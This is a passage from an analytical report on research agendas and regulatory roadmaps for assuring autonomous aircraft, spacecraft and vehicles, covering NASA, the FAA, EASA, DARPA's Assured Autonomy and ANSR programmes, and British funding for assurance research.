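In January 2016 NASA discussed these problems with people who would have to build, operate or approve such aircraft. *Workshop on Assurance for Autonomous Systems for Aviation* (Brat, Davies and colleagues, 2016) describes the two-day meeting in San Diego with manufacturers, delivery operators, retailers, academics and government bodies. About 70 people attended the opening session, whose panel included speakers from Lockheed Martin, the drone maker AeroVironment and the University of Michigan.

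NASA asked whether existing assurance methods were adequate for autonomy, and whether engineers should limit autonomy where those methods were not. It also asked whether assurance had to come at the expense of performance, how to analyse the handover of control from a machine to a person, and what to do about systems already in use whose developers had not worked to the necessary assurance level. The organisers also asked whether assurance could become quicker and require less specialised skill. That matters to small drone companies, which may not employ anyone who can write a mathematical proof.

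The most frequent proposal was to verify that a system never does what it must not do, instead of verifying everything it will do, which can greatly reduce the work. To show that a network finds runways, engineers need evidence about every kind of runway in every kind of light. They can more easily show that the aircraft never descends below 200 feet unless a second, independent instrument agrees with the camera. Apker, of the Naval Research Laboratory, was building a run-time monitor to enforce rules of this kind that were written in formal logic.

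But obeying prohibitions doesn't show that an aircraft can do its job, since one that never leaves the ground obeys them all. Engineers also have to think of each prohibition before they can check it. According to the FAA, US regulations require the designer to show both that equipment performs its intended function and that any failures are acceptable. Prohibitions could make the second easier to show without helping much with the first.

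Several participants suggested licensing autonomous systems, as states license drivers, instead of certifying them. The Department of Defense working group had already raised a similar idea. One participant asked why safety should depend on predictable software when human pilots are not predictable either, and the reply was that pilots hold licences, not certificates. But autonomous systems would need a much longer test than human drivers do. A driving examiner can assume that a candidate who stops for a child will also stop for a child in fancy dress, whereas Allen, who ran an autonomy laboratory at NASA, told the workshop that machines cannot learn by analogy and often fail when they meet something similar but not identical to what they know.

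Brat and colleagues also report that cooperation between people and machines was the largest barrier to certification standards. Nobody knows exactly how much pilots contribute to safety, so nobody can say how much a machine that replaces one must contribute. The National Research Council had put the roles of people and systems in its lower-ranked group. The two may not really disagree, since the council was ranking research projects and the NASA organisers were choosing points from a discussion, but a sponsor who read both would get different advice.

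The technical gaps included formal methods that offered too little support for reasoning about probabilities and existing certification standards that did not deal adequately with systems that learn. Participants disagreed about whether cybersecurity belonged in those standards. Gu, a roboticist at West Virginia University, questioned whether anyone should attempt assured autonomy in unstructured environments. Thurling of AeroVironment proposed starting with easy cases, such as drones over farmland, and leaving parcel delivery for later.

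### What NASA did with the agenda

By August 2016 NASA had a draft roadmap for a research priority called "Assured Autonomy for Aviation Transformation". *ARMD Strategic Thrust 6* (Ballin, 2016) divided the roadmap into three periods. Until 2025, aircraft and air traffic systems would carry out single functions within set bounds. Between 2025 and 2035 they would take on whole missions as trust in them grew, and after 2035 groups of them would work together towards goals that people had set only in general terms.

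The roadmap contained 30 research challenges under five themes, one of which was assurance, verification and validation. NASA staff drew the challenges from seven documents, including the council's study and the Defense Science Board's 2012 report. Ballin also charted which of NASA's challenges corresponded to the tasks in the council's eight projects, which is better evidence of the council's influence than a citation.

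Defense Media Network reported that NASA outlined six strategic thrusts for aeronautics in the summer of 2013, the year before the council's study appeared, so the idea of organising its research this way did not come from the council. NASA also gave assurance more prominence than the council had suggested. The council considered NASA suited to all eight projects, but particularly to those on simulation, nontraditional technologies, and safety and efficiency.

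Ballin listed 17 candidate products for the period to 2025. One was a scale-model aircraft that would "refuse to crash" in selected emergencies. Another was a drone that would select a crash site where it would hurt nobody after several simulated faults had made it lose control. The product most relevant to certification was a first set of standards for run-time assurance and for approval that continues during operation. NASA cannot issue such standards alone, so it planned to broker an agreement between regulators and industry.

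NASA received 46 comments on the draft. One critic thought the scope was so broad that it could support nearly any autonomy research, and that good work might never combine to solve a specific problem. Another objected that the rest of the industry did not seem to be moving towards the collaborating systems described in the draft's final period. Several wanted a clearer path to certification. The draft contained no budget, and Ballin presented it as a guide for later commitments.

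Some of the work went ahead in NASA's System-Wide Safety project. Neogi (2025), in *In-time aviation safety management systems for increasingly autonomous wildland firefighting operations*, divides the project's research into operational safety and design safety, and places design safety under the autonomy thrust. NASA lists "Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance" among the project's technical challenges. NASA says the design work is meant to replace slow assurance by testing with automated assurance based on proof and other evidence, so that aviation can use machine learning at low risk. Neogi had co-written the report on the 2016 workshop and so could have brought its findings into the project.

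On the operational side, real-time safety assurance was already one of NASA's thrusts in 2013. That priority led to a study by the National Academies, who noted in it that the subject was one of the agency's focus areas, as the Flight Safety Foundation reported. NASA set up the System-Wide Safety project partly in response to the Academies' 2018 recommendations.

NASA also paid for a longer-range agenda. In a solicitation that SpaceRef published, it asked for proposals to set out what verification methods autonomous aviation would need by 2045. The scope covered whole aircraft and ground systems that use AI, but not methods for the AI alone. To gather material, Boeing and NASA invited industry, academics and government to a one-day meeting in California (*2022 Autonomy Verification & Validation Workshop*, 2022).

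### The regulators' roadmaps

The FAA wrote its roadmap after its research advisory committee recommended one in 2022. In *Roadmap to AI/ML at the FAA*, Pham (2023), the agency's chief adviser on AI, quoted the committee's aircraft safety subcommittee, which had advised in spring 2022 that industry needed a phased plan for regulatory guidance. According to an FAA briefing (2024), staff started writing in May 2023, discussed drafts with industry twice and released the document in August 2024.

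Its most important choice was to distinguish learned AI from learning AI. Learned AI finishes training before it enters service and does not change while in use. The manufacturer may use data recorded in flight to train a better version, but it has to assure each new version before using it. Learning AI continues to change in service. If 200 aircraft each adjusted a runway-finding network after every landing, the airline would soon have 200 different, untested networks. The designer would have to assure the learning process itself, and the FAA thinks this might require new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification.

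The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI because they state what equipment must achieve, not how engineers must build it. New methods for showing compliance are still needed. In 2024, the FAA estimated that internationally agreed methods for safety-critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years. It gave learning AI a lower priority and expected work on it to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years.

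The National Research Council had put the behaviour of adaptive systems in its most urgent group, whereas the FAA planned to start with functions whose failure would do little harm, and with experimental aircraft and small drones, much as Thurling had proposed. Both choices make sense. A research sponsor should start early on problems that will take a long time, while a regulator has applicants waiting and can approve only what it knows how to check. The FAA also wanted researchers to concentrate on questions they could answer in time to inform a decision, but if every sponsor did the same, the problem of learning AI would remain unsolved.

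The boundary is also less clear in practice than in the definitions. A manufacturer that retrains its network every week comes close to continuous learning, though the FAA acknowledges that the need to assure each version will limit how often manufacturers can retrain. A network that never changes can also become unreliable if its operating conditions change.

The regulator was more specific than the council about timing. It gave the quarter in which it expected to draft a policy statement (the end of 2024), publish position papers on particular uses (early 2026) and finish several research tasks. But it could not give dates for the industry standard for learned AI or the advisory circulars that would describe settled methods, because both depended on agreement with others. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final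 report on a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

The FAA and NASA are exploring an approach that would replace the chain of requirements with an argument that a system has three "overarching properties". For the runway-finding network, *intent* means that the engineers have defined the right task, and *correctness* means that the network performs it in the conditions they foresaw. *Innocuity* means that whatever else the network has learned does no unacceptable harm, even if it sometimes mistakes a motorway for a runway. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. The workshop's proposal to verify what a system must not do addressed the same problem.

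Run-time assurance could help with innocuity, but the agency asks why a trusted fallback that can guarantee safety should serve only as the backup. Usually the fallback can keep the aircraft safe but cannot complete the planned flight. If it could do both, the applicant would have to explain why the aircraft needs the learned component.

EASA started earlier. According to the trade publication AIN, EASA's first roadmap, in February 2020, was a 30-page basis for discussion with industry, and the second added experience from actual projects. The second, *EASA's Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), was still current in September 2026, although EASA promises on its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* page to amend the roadmap every year.

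EASA classifies AI systems by what is left for people to do. At Level 0, the AI only processes information, with no link to a decision. At Level 1, it assists a person, for example by comparing options for a pilot, who then chooses. A Level 2 system acts under human oversight, and a Level 3 system may operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

| | FAA | EASA |
|---|---|---|
| Main distinction between systems | Whether the AI keeps learning in service, and how much harm a failure could do | How much the person still does |
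| Relation between people and AI | The AI is a tool and cannot be a copilot | People and AI may cooperate or collaborate |
| Ethics | Only where it affects safety | Part of the framework for trustworthy AI |
| Expected rules | Existing regulations, with criteria worked out project by project | New general specifications, then rules for each area of aviation |

These classifications describe different properties of a system, and an authority could use both. For example, a Level 1 assistant might keep learning in service, while a Level 3 aircraft might run a network that never changes. The difference over language matters more in practice. The FAA argues that if people treat a program as a colleague, they may expect it to fail as a person would and lose sight of who is responsible for it. The same reasoning is also an argument against licensing machines the way states license drivers.

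EASA has moved further towards formal rules, partly because the European Union's AI Act requires specifications for aviation. It published its first proposal in November 2025, covering systems that assist or cooperate with people. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the comment period closed in March and that the agency had not responded to the comments by September. EASA had therefore not adopted its first specifications more than six years after its first roadmap. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA's latest draft guidance, from June 2026, extends to Level 3 and, according to the agency, completes the technical scope of the 2023 roadmap.

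### Spaceflight

Aviation's gradual approach is hard to copy in space. When Mars is 200 million kilometres away, a radio signal from a lander takes about 11 minutes to reach Earth. The descent through the atmosphere takes about seven, so the lander reaches the ground about four minutes before controllers receive any signal from the descent. In *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, a student poster from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Lin and Logsdon (2026) observe that such delays shift decisions, monitoring and failure response from operators to the spacecraft. They add that evidence about a single AI model does not automatically apply to the complete system.

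Flight tests are also scarce. Aviation Week's *Agility Matters* (2024) points out that a spacecraft costs much more to test than a quadcopter or even an F-16 fighter. Under the formula that RAND applied to self-driving cars, ten successful landings and no failures would let engineers say with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of failure was below 26 per cent. After one success, the limit would be 95 per cent. Nearly all the evidence therefore has to come from analysis, simulation and tests on Earth. However, a robotic probe seldom endangers anyone, so its operators can accept a risk of losing it that no aviation regulator would allow for an aircraft carrying passengers.

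The Keck Institute for Space Studies, at the California Institute of Technology, devoted a short course, *Too Distant, Too Uncertain, Too Unforgiving*, to the problem on 20 October 2026. The programme had four talks. Nesnas, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, covered current practice, in which scientists and engineers choose a feasible mission with as little risk as possible, make the hardware robust and test it. This works best when they know roughly what the spacecraft will encounter. A mission into unfamiliar terrain needs autonomy more, but its designers have less to test against.

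Two of the other speakers came from outside space exploration, in line with the 2016 workshop's advice to learn from other fields. Wolff represented General Motors, which relies on large AI models in its self-driving research, and Sorice represented Shield AI, which makes software that pilots aircraft. Their methods may transfer to space more easily than their evidence, because engineers can repeat a test many times with cars and aircraft. The symposium that accompanied the course aimed to start a joint search for a new approach to assurance and build a community that could put it into practice.

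Keane, also of JPL, discussed missions 20 to 30 years away, including long drives across the Moon and groups of cooperating robots. In his outline, he asked whether autonomy is essential. It is essential for a Mars landing because of the communication delay. A signal to the Moon and back takes less than three seconds, so people on Earth could steer a slow rover there. The case for autonomy on a long lunar drive would have to rest on speed, limited power and data, or the cost of keeping operators at the controls for months.

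## DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, 2017 to 2022

In August 2017 DARPA announced the Assured Autonomy programme and invited researchers to compete for a place in it. DARPA would fund the work itself, whereas most of the defence and aviation agendas described research that others would have to pay for. Over four years the winning teams were to build tools for designing vehicles that learn, monitoring them in operation and keeping the safety argument up to date.

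### The link to the earlier agendas

On 15 August 2017, Neema showed applicants a slide that quoted the 2015 strategy and the Defense Science Board's 2016 study. The quoted passages explain why the Pentagon needed such a programme, but not what it should contain. According to the board, the decision to deploy autonomous systems must rest on trust that they will work and will not cause "high-regret, unintended consequences". The slide also cites a newspaper report on a fatal Tesla crash.

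The public announcement a day later was closer to the 2016 study. DARPA (2017) repeated the board's point that operators must be able to tell whether a deployed system is working reliably, and to act if it is not. It also made measuring trustworthiness during operation one of the programme's aims. But the 2015 strategy had also called for monitoring during operation, so the similarity does not show which document DARPA drew on.

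The programme was funded in fiscal year 2018, which began less than seven weeks after the briefing. DARPA must have planned that spending earlier, so quotations on slides for applicants cannot show what led to it. An internal memo from 2016 giving the reasons for starting the programme would be much stronger evidence. DARPA was still using the board's study as a reference point in June 2022, when it sought proposals for a successor programme and described progress in the six years since the study appeared.

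### Evidence with conditions attached

Engineers can model a conventional control system, prove properties of the model and test the rest in simulation. Neema considered the resulting evidence as good as the models and test coverage behind it, but only for systems that do not learn and that operate in well-understood surroundings. A vehicle that learns from data may meet conditions unlike those in the data, and it may change after testing ends.

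Neema proposed using conditional evidence, which holds only under stated assumptions, and having the vehicle check those assumptions as it operates. This was how the programme meant to put continual assurance into practice.

The briefing's example was an autonomous ship that has to follow COLREGS, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. These rules normally require a ship under engine power to give way to a sailing boat, so the autonomous ship has to recognise what kind of vessel it has met. In the first phase of the example, a trained classifier identifies the vessel from camera images.

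Invented numbers make it possible to follow one piece of evidence through the programme. Suppose the ship travels at *v*<sub>s</sub> = 8 m/s towards a sailing boat that approaches at up to *v*<sub>b</sub> = 4 m/s. The ship needs *t* = 50 seconds to turn clear, and its designers want a margin of *m* = 200 metres at the end of the turn. It therefore has to recognise the boat at a distance of

$$d = (v_s + v_b)\,t + m = (8 + 4) \times 50 + 200 = 800 \text{ metres}$$

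The classifier recognises sailing boats at 900 metres in clear weather. The ship will therefore pass safely as long as the boat is no faster than 4 m/s, the air is clear, and the camera's images resemble those the engineers used for training.

The programme's first technical area, Design for Assurance, was responsible for producing this evidence. The physics of the turn suits mathematical proof, and a single proof can cover every boat speed up to 4 m/s because the fastest boat is the worst case. Proving anything about the classifier is harder, since nobody can define a sailing boat in pixels. A simulator can instead generate thousands of scenes with different waves, light and sails, and search for those in which the classifier recognises the boat too late. Neema wanted simulators that would push the system towards behaviour its designers had not expected, and tools that would automatically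 turn each assumption into a monitor.

The monitors were part of Assurance Monitoring and Control. Radar can check the boat's speed, and a visibility sensor can check how clear the air is. Checking that images still resemble the training data is less direct. One simple method is to train a second classifier to tell recent images from training images. If it is right only half the time, the two sets look alike, and if it is right 95 per cent of the time, the images have changed. This does not show whether the change matters. A red sunset alters every image without necessarily hiding a boat, while a white sail can disappear against white cloud in an otherwise ordinary image. Teams in this area also worked on safety-aware learning, in which a vehicle that learns by trial and error keeps its trials within safe limits.

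Suppose haze cuts the recognition distance to 600 metres. At 8 m/s the ship needs 800 metres, so the evidence no longer supports the claim that it will pass safely. Software from the third area, Dynamic Assurance, would re-evaluate the assurance case. If the ship slows to 4 m/s and the turn still takes 50 seconds, it needs 600 metres, and the claim holds again. A simple run-time monitor would have handed control to a fallback, which might have stopped the ship. To evaluate a case at sea, software needs claims and links that have precise logical meanings, because it cannot reliably evaluate an argument written in ordinary English. Neema therefore asked for a formal language for assurance cases and a way to estimate how much confidence each one deserved.

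The fourth area, Integration and Experimentation, supplied vehicles and test problems. Its teams could send the ship towards a real boat in haze. If the classifier did not recognise the boat until it was 500 metres away, the simulation had been wrong and the engineers would have to correct it. Neema barred any organisation from winning work both in this area and in the other three, so that toolmakers would not run the tests of their own tools. The problems had to be unclassified, and the toolmakers had to plan for two different vehicles to show that their methods suited more than one.

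Conditional evidence can mislead if the list of conditions is incomplete. The example has a fourth, easily overlooked assumption that the ship meets one boat at a time. In a regatta, turning away from one boat may bring the ship towards another, and a monitor can detect that the assumption has failed only if an engineer wrote it down.

Opponents are a further difficulty, because somebody who knows which assumptions the ship checks may find a way to deceive it without breaking any of them. Neema's stated goal was to guarantee safety in adversarial environments, but by March 2019 DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) described the goal as safety in "uncertain" environments. SoS-VO's *Supply Chain Dilemmas* (2021), a set of slides on a website for security researchers, lists a separate programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. DARPA may have left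 deliberate deception largely to that programme, or it may only have changed the wording.

### The targets

Neema gave applicants illustrative targets for the three phases, which were to last 18, 15 and 15 months. Applicants had to propose measures suited to their own methods.

| Measure | Before the programme | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that verification can handle | 10 or more, without learning-enabled components | 20 | 40 | 100 |
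| Learning-enabled components | None | 1 to 2, low complexity | 2 to 4, medium | 4 to 6, high |
| Monitoring overhead | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in the assurance case | Not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials, as a share of the baseline | 10,000 to 100,000 trials | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A dimension is one quantity that can vary. A simple model of a ship has four: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. Twenty dimensions are therefore enough for five vessels, 40 for ten and 100 for 25. Doubling the dimensions squares the number of combinations, so no method that checks cases one by one could meet the target. The teams had to find proofs that cover whole ranges of cases, like the one for boat speeds.

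Meeting the targets for conditional evidence makes the targets for monitoring harder to meet. In Phase 1, ten pieces of evidence share an overhead of 50 per cent of the system's normal resource use, or 5 per cent each. In Phase 3, a thousand pieces share 10 per cent, or 0.01 per cent each. If every piece needed its own monitor, each monitor's overhead would have to be 500 times smaller in Phase 3 than in Phase 1. Some pieces can share a monitor, since a single visibility sensor serves every piece that assumes clear air.

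Cutting the trials was the boldest target. By the formula RAND used for car mileage, 10,000 trials without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A thousandfold cut would leave ten trials, which could show only that the rate is below 26 per cent, the same limit as for ten spacecraft landings. Nearly all the confidence would have to come from proof, simulation and monitoring. DARPA said in its announcement that simulation offered very little confidence about rare, severe events, so the programme could meet this target responsibly only if its new simulation methods were much better or its proofs covered most of those events.

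### The money

The programme received $15.7 million in fiscal year 2018 and $17.52 million in 2019, and DARPA requested $25.55 million for 2020. The whole defence department appears to have planned about $9 million of research on testing and verifying autonomy in 2015. These figures may not cover the same kinds of work, but this single DARPA programme had a larger budget than the effort the 2015 strategy was meant to coordinate.

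DARPA attributed Assured Autonomy's 46 per cent increase for 2020 to faster development and to tests on several vehicles. The programme belonged to a budget project on artificial intelligence and human-machine symbiosis, which rose from $69.2 million in 2018 to a requested $161.2 million in 2020, mostly because of new programmes. Assured Autonomy's share fell from 23 to 16 per cent because the project's other research grew faster. A programme on AI that can explain its conclusions received nearly the same amounts in all three years.

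According to the budget document, the teams were to produce test problems, methods for enforcing safety limits and a formal language for assurance cases in 2019. In 2020 they were to make verification work on larger systems, build monitors for changes in the data and find out how sensitive their methods were to modelling assumptions. For the ship, a sensitivity check would test whether the claim still holds if the turn takes longer than 50 seconds. At 55 seconds the ship needs 860 metres and the claim holds, but at 60 seconds it needs 920 metres, which is further than the classifier can recognise a boat.

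### Three demonstrations

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that by the end of the first phase, the teams had run their tools on an aircraft, a military ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle. This was earlier than in Neema's illustration, which used only simulation in the first two phases and tested a physical vehicle in the third.

Boeing ran the aircraft tests with teams from the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT Inc. The aircraft had to taxi along the centre line and avoid obstacles. At design time the engineers used VerifAI, a Berkeley toolkit that analyses how a system behaves in uncertain surroundings, using formal descriptions of both. In operation, an "eyes-closed" safety kernel detected unusual inputs and selected a safe response.

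The teams first used a simulator and then a small test aircraft. In the live exercise, the software detected an obstacle and steered the aircraft round it. When the camera image became noisy or blocked, the software stopped the aircraft until it was safe to continue. The exercise shows that the parts can work together on a real aircraft. However, taxiing is a relatively easy case, because an aircraft on the ground can always stop. DARPA does not say how many runs the teams made, how often the software missed an obstacle or how often it stopped unnecessarily. Without that last figure, readers cannot distinguish a good system from one that stays safe by stopping too often.

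HRL Laboratories worked with the Army on the Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. Its engineers used mathematical analysis to find conditions under which a neural network would behave unsafely, then simulated those conditions to confirm the prediction. This is a stronger test than searching for failures at random, because the simulation could have contradicted the analysis.

On the vehicle, a learned component sorted the points measured by lidar, a laser sensor, into ground and everything else, so that the vehicle could identify obstacles and steer round them. HRL verified that the component had certain mathematical properties, and DARPA reports that it performed significantly better than a baseline system. DARPA does not name the properties or give the size of the improvement. A proof that the component always returns an answer in time, for instance, would be useful but would not show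 that the answer is right. A monitor measured how far the vehicle's behaviour departed from the mathematical model. Of the three demonstrations, this one comes closest to the programme's central idea, because the proof applies to the model and the monitor checks whether the model still fits.

Northrop Grumman provided the undersea vehicle and worked with Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania. Vanderbilt built ALC, a set of connected tools for designing, training and verifying learning-enabled components. The vehicle had to inspect equipment on the seafloor without a map. It needed only basic guidance instead of step-by-step instructions, and it completed in one mission what would usually take several. DARPA reports that the mission took significantly less time and energy. These results show why the Navy might want such a vehicle, but they are little help in judging how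 likely it is to damage the equipment.

These descriptions cannot be compared with the targets, because DARPA's account gives no figures for the number of dimensions, monitoring overhead, amount of conditional evidence or reduction in trials. The teams may have measured all of these, since applicants had to propose their own measures. Neema judged that the methods still needed important work before anyone could deploy them. In the second phase, the methods were to cover more hazards, handle changes in the environment better and respond better when something went wrong.

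### What became of the tools

DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), the solicitation for the successor programme, reports that by June 2022 Assured Autonomy had produced results in each of its three research areas: verification tools that can explore a system's behaviour comprehensively, monitors and recovery methods for components that behave in ways their designers did not expect, and a framework for assurance cases. The framework supports the claim that engineers have identified the *major* hazards and dealt with their causes, which is more modest than the guarantees promised in 2017. The office that wrote this assessment had also run the programme and was seeking proposals to build on its results.

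Unlike the results of much military research, the programme's tools were meant for the public. Neema intended them for commercial as well as defence engineers and refers readers to an online portal where they can find them. *DARPA Assured Autonomy*, from the research institute SRI, adds another tool, TrinityAI, which SRI developed to make AI models more resistant to attack and their decisions easier to audit. Publishing the tools makes adoption possible, but it does not show that a manufacturer has built one into its design process or that a certification authority has accepted the resulting evidence.

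The Pentagon's operational test office at least knew about the programme, as it published a description of it in May 2022. The department's 2025 guidebook recommends run-time monitors and assurance cases, but the 2015 strategy had already done so, so this does not show that DARPA's tools influenced the guidebook.

### Repairing the component

The successor, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), responded to two problems that better assurance had exposed. In announcing it, DARPA (2022) admitted that high levels of autonomy remained elusive despite the improvements.

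One problem was that a fault in a neural network can be hard to fix even after engineers find it. If the ship's classifier misses boats with dark sails, engineers can add pictures of such boats to the training data and retrain it. Retraining may not remove the fault, and because it can change the whole network, it may create a new fault elsewhere. The engineers would also have to check which of their old evidence still applies.

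The other problem was that a vehicle can be safe and still fail at its job. Suppose a ship meets 200 other vessels on a voyage, and its monitor triggers the fallback in 2 per cent of the encounters. The ship avoids every collision, but its chance of finishing the voyage without an interruption is 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or less than 2 per cent. If the monitor triggers the fallback in only 0.1 per cent of encounters, the chance is 82 per cent. Improving the monitor can achieve this only if many of its alarms are false. Otherwise, the component it monitors has to make fewer mistakes.

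To remedy this, ANSR proposes combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit facts and rules. For example, a network might label a distant shape a rowing boat when radar shows it moving at 15 m/s. The system would reject that label because of a rule that rowing boats do not move so fast, then look for another that fits both the image and the rules. During training, the system could alternate between fitting the network to the data and searching for a small program, built from known concepts, that reproduces the data. Engineers can analyse such a program with formal methods much more easily than a network's weights.

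DARPA supported the idea with two earlier results. In one, a system learned to control a vehicle through small programs that engineers could verify, and it avoided crashes in an environment it had not seen before. In the other, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of how objects were positioned, which raised accuracy by 30 to 40 per cent in several cases. Both results concerned single tasks, whereas ANSR's test case is a complete reconnaissance mission in a crowded city, in which a soldier only chooses the area. The vehicle has to move safely, distinguish combatants from civilians and work out what is happening. It would also carry a payload for military effects, and a person would supervise its use.

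ANSR's assurance work extends the idea of conditional evidence. Teams have to map the conditions in which a system satisfies its specification and those in which nobody can show that it does, and estimate the risk in the latter. ANSR also has a red team, which tries to disprove the other teams' assurance claims, for example by changing what moves in a scene and how. The target is to lose less than 5 per cent of performance under such changes. Assured Autonomy had separated the testers from the toolmakers, but its plan did not include a team specifically to attack the safety argument.

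Another target, a tenfold improvement on existing systems, is not entirely clear. DARPA estimated in 2022 that existing methods would recognise 60 per cent of objects in images and video after training on a moderate amount of data. Accuracy cannot rise tenfold from 60 per cent, but the error rate could fall tenfold, from 40 per cent to 4. Ordinary machine learning has also improved a great deal since 2022, so beating that baseline would now be weaker evidence that adding symbolic reasoning helps.

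DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names the teams for the later programme. SRI, Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins Aerospace won the work on assurance, and all four had taken part in Assured Autonomy. Their experience could keep the first programme's methods in use even if nobody outside it used its tools. The overlap may also mean that few groups can do such work, and that the same groups now judge what needs funding next. The red team comes from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which did not win work in the other areas.

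ANSR has been a smaller programme than Assured Autonomy. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), drawing on the Pentagon's budget estimates, gives its budget as $9.62 million for fiscal year 2023, $14 million for 2024, $19 million for 2025 and $4 million for 2026. The four-year total of $46.6 million is less than the $58.8 million planned for the first three years of Assured Autonomy. The market research firm attributes the 2026 drop to a budget reorganisation and, probably, to the programme nearing its end. SRI's share, which its *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* gives as $5.4 million, is one of the largest that can be traced.

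The solicitation set out three phases over four years from January 2023, which would put a live exercise at a military site around the end of 2026. The schedule may have slipped, because DARPA did not announce the teams until September 2023. DARPA's *ANSR* programme page still presents the benefits of hybrid algorithms as a hypothesis and reports no results.

Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, presented a new two-year programme from a different DARPA office than Assured Autonomy. Its teams must combine machine learning with logical rules so that software can automatically prove each answer correct, and the error rate must be no higher than that of the best existing systems. Grosof wants guardrails built into models, whereas Assured Autonomy placed monitors around components that it could not fully verify.

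The number of combinations is a problem here too, because a complete table of probabilities for 600 true-or-false statements would need more than 10<sup>180</sup> entries. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 61,440 entries are enough, but the groups may not be independent. For example, two sensors that each fail 1 per cent of the time will fail together once in 10,000 times if their failures are unrelated, but nearly once in 100 if haze causes most of the failures in both.

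## British and European programmes, from 2014

Britain's national robotics strategy of 2014 was mainly a plan for economic growth. In 2016 the people who wrote it helped to write a second agenda for a charity concerned with safety. That agenda moved assurance near the top of its list of priorities. The charity then paid for a research programme at the University of York, which began in 2018, the year DARPA's teams were due to start work.

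### A strategy for growth

In 2013 the Technology Strategy Board, a government innovation agency now called Innovate UK, set up a special interest group to write the strategy. According to the trade magazine Drives & Controls, the group wanted Britain to specialise in niches such as undersea vehicles, tiny sensor-carrying drones and machines for dismantling nuclear plants. The Engineer's *The robot innovation challenge* reported that the group also consulted the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of the main funders of university research, before the strategy appeared.

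David Lane, a professor at Heriot-Watt University, and Rob Buckingham, an engineer, co-wrote the document, which made eight recommendations. Most were about investment, coordination and publicity. The sixth came closest to assurance, calling for continued dialogue with people who write standards and regulations.

Clark (2015), the science minister, replied to all eight of the strategy's recommendations in March 2015. His *Response to the Robotics and Autonomous Systems Strategy* listed a good deal of public spending under the strategy's headings, but much of it had other origins. A £35 million package for laboratory equipment dated from 2013. The £19 million for driverless car trials was aligned with a separate strategy for the motor industry, and £4 million for a centre on uncrewed boats came through a defence partnership. Another £20 million had gone to four doctoral training centres in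 2014, including one won by Lane. Clark did announce a new £5 million grant for mobile robotics at Oxford.

Clark offered no research money in reply to the sixth recommendation. He pointed to work already under way, including an international standard for personal care robots, a review of the rules for testing driverless cars and British guidance on uncrewed aircraft that other countries had adopted.

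The group had also asked for a leadership council to oversee the strategy, and Clark agreed to create one. The National Audit Office's *Research and development case study* (2017) lists a university network, the special interest group and two technology centres as the bodies coordinating British robotics research, but no such council. It names government departments, research councils, Innovate UK, industry and the European Union as funders. No single organisation could have carried out the strategy. The special interest group may have had more effect by bringing people together, since the UK government's *Science landscape seminar* credits it in part for better communication between departments, universities and industry.

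### The charity's review

Lloyd's Register Foundation is a charity that owns Lloyd's Register, a company that provides independent assurance for high-risk assets such as ships and energy plants. The foundation's *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* (2016) aimed to identify how robots could improve safety and to find "white spaces" where the charity's support could make a difference. Lane and Buckingham were two of its five principal authors. The review drew on an online consultation and a two-day workshop in London, and its list of panel members includes nine people from the foundation or its company.

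The review warned in 2016 that a system that keeps learning in service may undermine the results of its certification tests. Its authors expected assurance processes for learning systems to emerge between 2021 and 2026. In 2024, the FAA made a related distinction between learned AI, which is fixed before use, and learning AI, which keeps changing in service.

The University of York (2017) cited the review when it announced a £12 million programme that November. Kelly (2018) called the programme "a response to the review" in the slides *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. The foundation contributed £10 million and York about £2 million, under a five-year contract from January 2018. The table lists the review's nine priority topics alongside the closest work in Kelly's outline.

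| Priority area in the review | Topics | Closest work in York's 2018 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Openness and sharing | Data standards; shared data sets; shared knowledge for robots to use | A public "body of knowledge" about assurance |
| Assurance and certification | Self-certification of assets; systems that learn | Research on deep learning and on safety cases that change during operation |
| Security and resilience | Cybersecurity; software integrity | Verification and monitoring, but no separate work on cybersecurity |
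| Public trust, understanding and skills | Ethical frameworks; training | Master's-level training and sessions for senior staff; some attention to what risks people accept |

The foundation thus most directly funded two of the nine topics, skills and the assurance of learning systems. It also funded trials on real machines, similar to the "living laboratories" the review had suggested for demonstrations.

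The link between the review and funding is much clearer than it was for the 2014 strategy. Lloyd's Register Foundation said in advance that it wanted to find something to fund, the grant came about a year later, and the recipient named the review as the reason. The foundation says its earlier reviews also led to £10 million for big data research at the Turing Institute, £9 million for nanotechnology and £10 million for resilience engineering.

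Despite this clear trail, the foundation might have funded assurance without the review, since it is a charity that owns an assurance company. The review says its recommendations fall mostly in that area because the foundation could add value there. Lane and Buckingham had given assurance little prominence when they wrote for a government seeking growth, which suggests that the commissioning body shaped the agenda at least as much as its authors did. However, none of the review's five principal authors worked at York, so they were not recommending a grant for their own university.

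### York's demonstrators

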